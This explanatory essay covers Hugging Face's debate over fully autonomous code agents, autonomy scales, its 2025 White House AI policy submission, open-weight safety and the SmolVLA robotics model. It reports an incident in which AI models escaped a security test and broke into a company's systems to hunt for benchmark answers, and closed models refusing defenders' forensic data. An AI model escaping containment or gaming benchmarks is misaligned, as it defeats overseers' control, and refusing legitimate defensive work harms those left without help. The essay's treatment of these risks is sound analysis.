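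They support this with a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example is a good argument for keeping people in charge of grave decisions, but a weaker one for banning code-writing agents, because the warning computers didn't write code.

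The paper also responds to arguments for full autonomy. Some supporters hope it would help explain human intelligence or make up for human irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system even if someone builds it.

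Safety risks are the main concern in the February abstract, while the October 2025 version focuses on the most extreme form of full autonomy. The narrower position is easier to defend, but it is less clear which existing agents the paper opposes.

### Whether smolagents is on the wrong side of the line

The ethicists took their levels from the smolagents launch post and changed the top one. Staron's *Agents, agents, better agents…* reproduces the original table, which ended with one agent starting another and had no row for writing code. The library's documentation now has such a row, which places "Code Agents" at the highest level of agency and describes them as able to define their own tools. Hugging Face's engineers therefore recommend the kind of agent that its ethicists, judging by their own table, want nobody to build. The two groups were also in contact, and both the post and the paper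 thank Aymeric Roucher, the author of smolagents.

Agents built with smolagents may fall outside the paper's definition of full autonomy, which includes the words "beyond predefined constraints", because smolagents comes with constraints. Imankulov used it to build a news reader that runs in a sandbox, may import three extra packages and stops after 15 steps. On a generous reading, this agent writes code within predefined constraints and is only semi-autonomous.

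However, one of those three packages sends web requests. The developer has limited which packages the agent may use without listing what it may do with them, so its code could contact any site the sandbox lets it reach. A stricter reader could call that "beyond predefined constraints". Neither reading works well as a general rule. If any limit counts, almost nothing is fully autonomous, because every program runs under some restriction, even if it is only the operating system's permissions. If the developer has to approve each possible action in advance, every code agent is fully autonomous.

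A more workable test is whether the agent can remove its own limits, which fits the paper's request for ways to verify that agents "cannot override human-specified constraints". By this test, an agent in a well-built sandbox is semi-autonomous, while the same agent with full access to someone's laptop may be fully autonomous. Whether smolagents produces a fully autonomous agent then depends on the user's settings. Hugging Face can't control those settings, since anyone can download the library and remove the checks.

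The paper's claim that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" looks wrong if ordinary code agents count as fully autonomous, because GPT-4 solved 22 percentage points more tasks when it wrote code. If they don't count, the claim is easier to accept, but the ban applies to far fewer products.

The two groups agree on the facts more than their recommendations suggest. The engineers acknowledge in their tutorial that code agents have more agency and that this "goes hand-in-hand with higher risk". They also advise against using agents when a fixed procedure would be enough. On a website for surfing trips, for example, a search bar and a contact form may handle every request with no risk of a model's mistakes. The engineers and the ethicists disagree about whether a sandbox makes the remaining risk acceptable.

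*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), a later paper, also opposes full autonomy but defines a fully autonomous AI differently, as one that develops its own objectives. A code agent working on a task set by its user would not qualify, however freely it programs.

### Objections to the levels

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by Mitchell and colleagues, argues that risk rises with autonomy, but it presents no measurements, such as accident counts or comparisons of error rates. Some of its markings also have little support. For example, it marks humanlikeness as a risk that grows with autonomy but explains only that it is present at every level. On the paper's Hub page, a reader posted a critique written by DeepSeek-R1, whose first complaint was the lack of empirical support.

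Some of the argument holds up without measurements. A developer who gives an agent ten tools can find the one that sends messages and switch it off. If the agent writes its own code, it may have many ways to send a message, and the developer has to think of them all or cut off its network access. This is a reason to expect the same agent with the same access to be riskier when it writes code, but it doesn't show how much riskier.

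In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues propose a way to measure part of this. They read the code that runs an agent and score the agent on the impact it can have and the oversight it receives. They tried this on applications built with AutoGen, another agent framework. The scores would show how autonomous an agent is, but someone would still have to compare them with records of harm.

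An agent's access may also matter more than its level of autonomy. The paper describes an agent that is connected to a bank account and could empty it. Such an agent needs only a few ordinary tools, so it could be at the third or fourth level, where a ban on full autonomy doesn't apply. A code agent that adds up numbers in a sandbox with no internet connection is at the fifth level but can do very little damage. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues could still write that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own.

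"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" partly answers this objection by saying that the balance of risk and benefit for semi-autonomous agents also depends on the task and on how people are involved. It therefore doesn't treat the first four levels as automatically safe. Letting the banking agent write code would probably make it even more dangerous. But the paper's one firm prohibition is based on the level of autonomy, so it would allow the agent that can empty the account and forbid the one that adds up numbers.

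Human approval is the usual remedy, but someone who has approved a hundred harmless actions may not read the next one. The paper similarly notes that people are more likely to wrongly trust a system that is right most of the time. An agent that rarely fails may therefore get the least careful supervision. One response is to ask for approval only before actions that could do serious harm or would be hard to undo, so that people see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one. The ethicists also want reliable ways to override an agent, which would help even when nobody noticed the mistake in advance.

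### Grading autonomy by the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, bases its scale on the user's role instead of the program's. From the lowest level of autonomy to the highest, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work, an approver signs off on what the agent proposes, and an observer only watches.

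"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" cites Mitchell and colleagues' argument but treats autonomy as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still ask permission, and a crude one can run unsupervised. The same smolagents program could appear at several points on the paper's scale, which is based on the user's role. A user who reads each piece of code before it runs is an approver, while one who starts the agent and leaves it alone is at most an observer.

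This scale handles the bank account example better, because an agent that spends money without asking ranks as highly autonomous whether it uses tools or code. It is less informative about the harm an agent could do if it goes wrong. Two agents may both have an observer, but the one that can write any program can cause more kinds of harm. The role is also a poor guide to how well someone fills it, since an approver who agrees to everything is an observer in practice. Developers could use both scales, using the Hugging Face levels to describe what an agent can do and the Knight levels to describe when a person can intervene. They would still need to consider what the agent has access to, which neither scale grades directly.

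### Code agents in 2026

Engineers have not followed a ban on code-writing agents. *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026) still lists code agents among the library's main features. But the library offered only E2B as a sandbox at launch, and by May 2026 it also supported Blaxel, Modal, Docker and a WebAssembly sandbox.

Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes software engineers who decide how much autonomy to give agents for each task. They keep it low where they want to limit risk or be able to reverse a change, and raise it for well-defined work, such as having many agents restructure a large codebase in parallel. He wants engineers to ask "what verification makes that level defensible". His approach is close to what Mitchell and colleagues recommend for semi-autonomous agents, but unlike them, he doesn't rule out any level of autonomy in principle.

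His list of current methods also includes agents that approve other agents' actions. Such agents could relieve people who have stopped reading approval requests, and may catch errors that a tired person would miss. But the user then moves from approver to observer on the Knight scale, and a web page that fools the first agent might also fool the second.

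## The White House submission and the open robotics posts

Avijit Ghosh, one of the four ethicists who opposed fully autonomous agents in February 2025, helped write Hugging Face's advice to the US government a month later. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public what the Trump administration should include in its forthcoming AI Action Plan. According to the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan*, the comment period ran for seven weeks and closed on 15 March. Hugging Face submitted its advice on 14 March, under the names of Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman.

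### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face (2025) grouped its requests under three "pillars", the first of which was support for open development. It asked the government to expand the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers computing and data, and to reserve some publicly funded computing for open-source projects. It also proposed tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public data collections. Publishers were selling data licences to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, and the company warned that good data was starting to cost as much as the computing for a frontier model.

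The second pillar was efficient and reliable AI. Hugging Face asked for research into small models, including ones that run on phones and similar devices. It also asked for federal standards on reporting how much energy a model uses, similar to the Energy Star label on appliances. It wanted agencies to learn how to evaluate the systems they buy, arguing that developers' private tests can't be compared with each other and get little outside scrutiny.

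Under the third pillar, security and standards, the company asked for better documentation of AI systems, modelled on the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. It wanted government and industry to evaluate models together, with open test data and tools. It recommended open-weight models for the most sensitive work because an agency can run them on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks.

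### Errors in the evidence

The submission relied on two examples to show that open models could compete, and it got a detail wrong in each. It claimed that OlympicCoder had beaten the latest Claude model on "complex math questions", but the contest problems were in programming. This looks like a slip, because a later passage refers to coding, as does Hugging Face's summary, *AI Policy @🤗: Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025).

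A bigger problem is that Hugging Face had built OlympicCoder from Chinese models, which made it an awkward example of American leadership. It does show how quickly a small team can build on other people's releases. It also suggests that American developers already depended on Chinese releases, which is arguably a better reason for the government to fund open models than the one Hugging Face gave.

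The other example was OLMo 2, a fully open model from the research institute Ai2, which the submission described as matching OpenAI's o1-mini. Ai2 had announced the largest version the day before. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) compares the model with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, both of which it beats on a set of academic benchmarks. Hugging Face probably confused GPT-4o mini, a small general model, with o1-mini, a reasoning model. In Interconnects' *Gemma 3, OLMo 2 32B, and the growing potential of open-source AI*, one of OLMo's developers compared it with the original GPT-4, then two years old. These comparisons still showed a big achievement for a fully open model, but they put open research further behind than the submission implied.

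The economic claim was the most misleading. Hugging Face told the White House that open technical systems have a "2000x multiplier effect", so $4 billion of investment could generate $8 trillion in value. It didn't name the study behind these figures. A year earlier, Hugging Face (2024) had cited nearly the same figures from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a Harvard Business School paper, but described the payoff as "over 1000x".

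That paper estimates that it would cost $4 billion to rewrite the most widely used open-source software once, and that companies would spend $8.8 trillion if each had to write the software it uses for itself. The ratio, a little over 2,000, measures how much duplicated work sharing prevents. It doesn't predict the return on another $4 billion, since new projects may never become as popular as the ones in the study. The estimates are also for ordinary software, whereas a language model costs much more to run than most programs and may be out of date within a year.

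Hugging Face also reported that 51% of surveyed companies using open-source AI tools saw a positive return, compared with 41% of the others. The difference may be because companies that choose open tools have more engineers who can make them work.

### The rival submissions and the Action Plan

OpenAI asked the White House for a federal policy that would override state AI laws and for developers to be free to train on copyrighted material. Anthropic wanted the government to test powerful models for national security risks, tighten export controls on chips and add 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. Hugging Face did not ask for controls on chips or on the release of models.

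The Action Plan, published in July 2025, had a section encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. It gave some of Hugging Face's reasons, such as that startups can avoid depending on a single supplier and that some organisations can't send sensitive data to a vendor. It let developers decide whether to release a model, and it backed NAIRR. This is close to what Hugging Face requested under its first pillar, but NAIRR already had many supporters, so the company's influence is hard to judge. The plan also took up testing frontier models for national security risks, as Anthropic had wanted. On energy, it concentrated on supplying more electricity and gave little attention to rating how much each model uses.

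Hugging Face lists further US submissions from 2025 on the national AI research strategy, draft standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ways to speed up American science.

### Whether open weights make AI safer

Hugging Face bases its security argument on the idea that AI systems "remain first and foremost digital information systems". People have spent decades learning to secure open-source software, partly by letting outsiders inspect it. If a model's training data and methods are public, inspectors can examine it closely enough to certify it for critical uses. If its weights are public, users can keep both the model and their data on a closed network.

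This argument is convincing for a hospital or a government agency, which wants the safest version of a model and will install fixes. It is much weaker for someone who wants to cause harm, because they can keep the old version or retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, wrote in 2024 that developers who release weights "cannot rescind access" to them and can't see what people do with them. Removing a model from Hugging Face doesn't help once users have copies to share, and the French company Mistral had released one of its models through BitTorrent, which has no central site to remove it from. NTIA's *Public Safety* added that open weights might help people without expertise make biological or chemical weapons. The agency's report nevertheless recommended monitoring the evidence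 instead of restricting releases.

The submission to the White House does not discuss the recall of weights or the removal of safeguards. Hugging Face had addressed both in March 2024, when NTIA asked about them. On recall, the company answered that platforms can limit a model's availability by adding warnings, restricting access or deleting it. Hugging Face had already acted against GPT-4chan, a model that tended to produce harassing text. It conceded that with torrents, removal would often depend on "alternative communication channels".

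Hugging Face agreed that training a model to refuse harmful requests is a limited safeguard. It preferred "safety by design", which includes leaving dangerous material out of the training data. StarCoder 2's developers had removed known malware from the open coding model's training data for this reason. Later research supports this approach, finding that models that never learned harmful material are harder to retrain for harmful uses. But a developer has to do this before releasing the model, and Hugging Face didn't ask the White House to require it.

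In its best argument of 2024, Hugging Face suggested that open weights are riskier than a closed model offered as a paid service only if the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the service doesn't offer, the service can recognise harmful output, and its safeguards withstand simple tricks. A request for malware can look much like a request for ordinary software, so a company that watches every request may still miss it. The argument weakens as the safeguards on closed models improve.

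Some of the company's other reassurances also depended on the state of AI at the time. In June 2024, Hugging Face (2024) told NIST that the realistic threat of AI-assisted chemical and biological attacks was low "with current technology", because attackers also need materials and laboratory skills. Attackers still need both, but the models are now far more capable.

Both sides can cite an incident from July 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* recounts that OpenAI's closed models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for benchmark answers. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data. But the refusals also suggest that closed models' safeguards stop some requests, even if they can't distinguish defenders from attackers.

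Three days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Hugging Face and other companies published a letter asking Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that his company had never wanted a ban. He agreed that open weights help competition but rejected the letter's claim that they reliably favour defenders. He proposed safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

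MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the administration's voluntary safety reviews appear to exclude open models. He accepts that people can strip an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes, but doesn't think this excuses a developer from adding them. He would ban models that fail a review and enforce the ban through cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face.

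MacCarthy and Hugging Face therefore both rely on making a dangerous model hard to find. This should work fairly well against casual misuse, especially for the largest models, which few people can store or run. It won't stop a well-funded group that has already downloaded a copy. If a model could help such a group do serious damage, only a decision made before release can prevent the harm, and Amodei's proposal deals with that case better than anything in Hugging Face's submission.

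### Open models in December 2026

Open models have become much stronger since the submission, so both its economic case and the safety objection matter more. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and agents. Amazon (2026) compared it with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and with leading closed models, including two from Anthropic. The scores are percentages of tasks completed:

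| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Amazon's software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

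An open model leads on DeepSWE, and Kimi is within two points of the closed models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. But the closed models are far ahead on long tasks and scientific work. Ergo beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the previous generation of closed models, on Amazon's software tasks, so it is fairer to say that open models are months behind than that they have caught up.

The open models have a clearer advantage on cost. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo averaged $1.41 per task, a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, but warns that its lower pass rate could reduce the savings. Dividing cost by pass rate gives about $2.16 per completed task for Ergo and $16.50 for Opus 5.5. Ergo remains much cheaper unless people have to spend a lot of time finding and fixing its failures.

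Ergo's licence lets people run, modify and share the model for free, but companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need Amazon's permission to sell access to it. In its security argument, Hugging Face gave the most credit to models with public training data, and a model can have open weights without making its training data public.

### LeRobot and the price of a robot

The submission devoted one sentence to robotics, claiming without figures that open-source robotics "helps lower costs" where expensive hardware keeps people out. Hugging Face's free robotics library, LeRobot, is a good test of the claim.

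The company launched LeRobot in 2024. In February 2025, its engineers added π0, a vision-language-action model from the startup Physical Intelligence. A post in May discussed whether volunteers' recordings could do for robotics what ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had done for image recognition. SmolVLA followed in June. In July, Hugging Face announced Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot starting at $299. It can move its head, see and talk, but it has no arms, so it is better suited to teaching programming than to research on handling objects.

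LeRobot users can build the SO-100, an arm with 3D-printed parts and cheap motors, for a little over $100 in parts. They generally need a second arm, which a person moves by hand while the first one copies it and the software records the movements. A pair still costs far less than an industrial research arm.

### How SmolVLA works

SmolVLA has 450 million parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's two parts. The first is a small vision-language model that takes in camera images, a written instruction and the current state of the robot's joints. To make it faster, the team kept only the first half of its language layers and limited each image to 64 tokens. The second, the "action expert", has about 100 million parameters and produces a chunk of 50 movement commands. Training on robot data changes only the action expert.

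The action expert learns through a method called flow matching. The training program mixes a recorded chunk of commands, A, with random noise, ε, and the network has to predict the difference between them:

mixture = τ × A + (1 − τ) × ε

target = ε − A

The number τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the mixture comes from the recorded command; the rest is noise. If the command is 0.8, the noise is 0.2 and τ is 0.5, the network receives 0.5 and should predict −0.6. To control a robot, the network starts with pure noise and subtracts a tenth of its prediction ten times. With perfect predictions, 0.2 would become 0.8.

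Predicting the commands directly is simpler, but people do the same task in different ways, and a model that averages their movements may produce one that nobody made. If half the demonstrators go left around a cup and half go right, the average path runs into the cup. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, flow matching succeeded 80.25% of the time and direct prediction 75.25%.

Producing 50 commands at once saves computation, but the robot then acts without a new observation until it has finished them, which takes about 1.7 seconds at 30 commands a second. In simulation, the success rate fell from 80.3% with a new observation after every command to 51.8% with one after every 50. The team therefore wrote software that requests the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. This cut the average time to pick up and place a cube from 13.75 seconds to 9.7. However, the score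 on a sorting task dropped from 70% to 50%, perhaps because the team had tuned the settings only for picking and placing.

### What the volunteers' data added

The team pretrained SmolVLA on 481 datasets that volunteers had uploaded to the Hub. The datasets contain 22,900 recorded attempts at tasks and 10.6 million frames. At 30 frames a second, that is roughly 100 hours, compared with the 10,000 hours used to train π0.

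The recordings needed a lot of cleaning. Some volunteers had left the placeholder "task desc" where the instruction should be, and others had written only "Hold" or "Up", or nothing. The team used a Qwen vision-language model to write new descriptions. Camera names were also inconsistent. A camera called "laptop" might be above the robot, beside it or on its wrist, which harmed training until the team sorted the views by hand. Sorting by hand would be hard for a collection many times larger.

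Shukor and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks and tested them on a real SO-100. They compared SmolVLA with π0 and with ACT, a small model that they trained separately for each task:

| Model | Pick and place | Stacking | Sorting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA with volunteers' data | 75 | 90 | 70 | 78.3 |
| SmolVLA without it | 80 | 40 | 35 | 51.7 |
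| π0 | 100 | 40 | 45 | 61.7 |
| ACT | 70 | 50 | 25 | 48.3 |

The paper calls these figures success rates, but they include partial credit. A robot that grasps the cube and then drops it gets half a point, so an average of 78.3 doesn't mean it finished 78.3% of its tasks. The volunteers' data improved results only in stacking and sorting. The five-point fall in picking and placing is probably too small to matter, but the 50-point gain in stacking is hard to attribute to chance.

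The comparison with π0 is less reliable. All of SmolVLA's pretraining data came from the SO-100, the same arm as in the test, which may have given it an advantage. On the newer SO-101, which wasn't in its pretraining data, it scored 90% at picking up a Lego brick and 50% when the brick was somewhere new. ACT scored 70% and 40%. The team didn't use that arm to test a version trained without the volunteers' data, so it is unclear how much that data helps on other robots.

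These results support the claim about costs, at least for simple tabletop tasks. People can download SmolVLA and fine-tune it on a single graphics chip, and in the team's comparison it trained about 40% faster than π0 and used a sixth of the memory. Openness also had a benefit that the submission didn't mention, which is that many people had built the same arm from the same free design, so their recordings were similar enough to combine.

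The project behind Hugging Face's free model relied on volunteers and used about 30,000 GPU hours, which would cost $60,000 at $2 an hour. A university group can avoid most of that expense if the model suits its robot, but not if it needs to start again with a different model.

Researchers were still building on SmolVLA in the autumn of 2026. *SmolVLA-MoE* (2026) adapts the design for robots that must learn many tasks, with a network that activates only some of its parts at a time. *SmoLSTM* (2026), which cites SmolVLA, adds a lasting memory to a compact model. This could help with long tasks, which Shukor and colleagues listed among SmolVLA's weaknesses.
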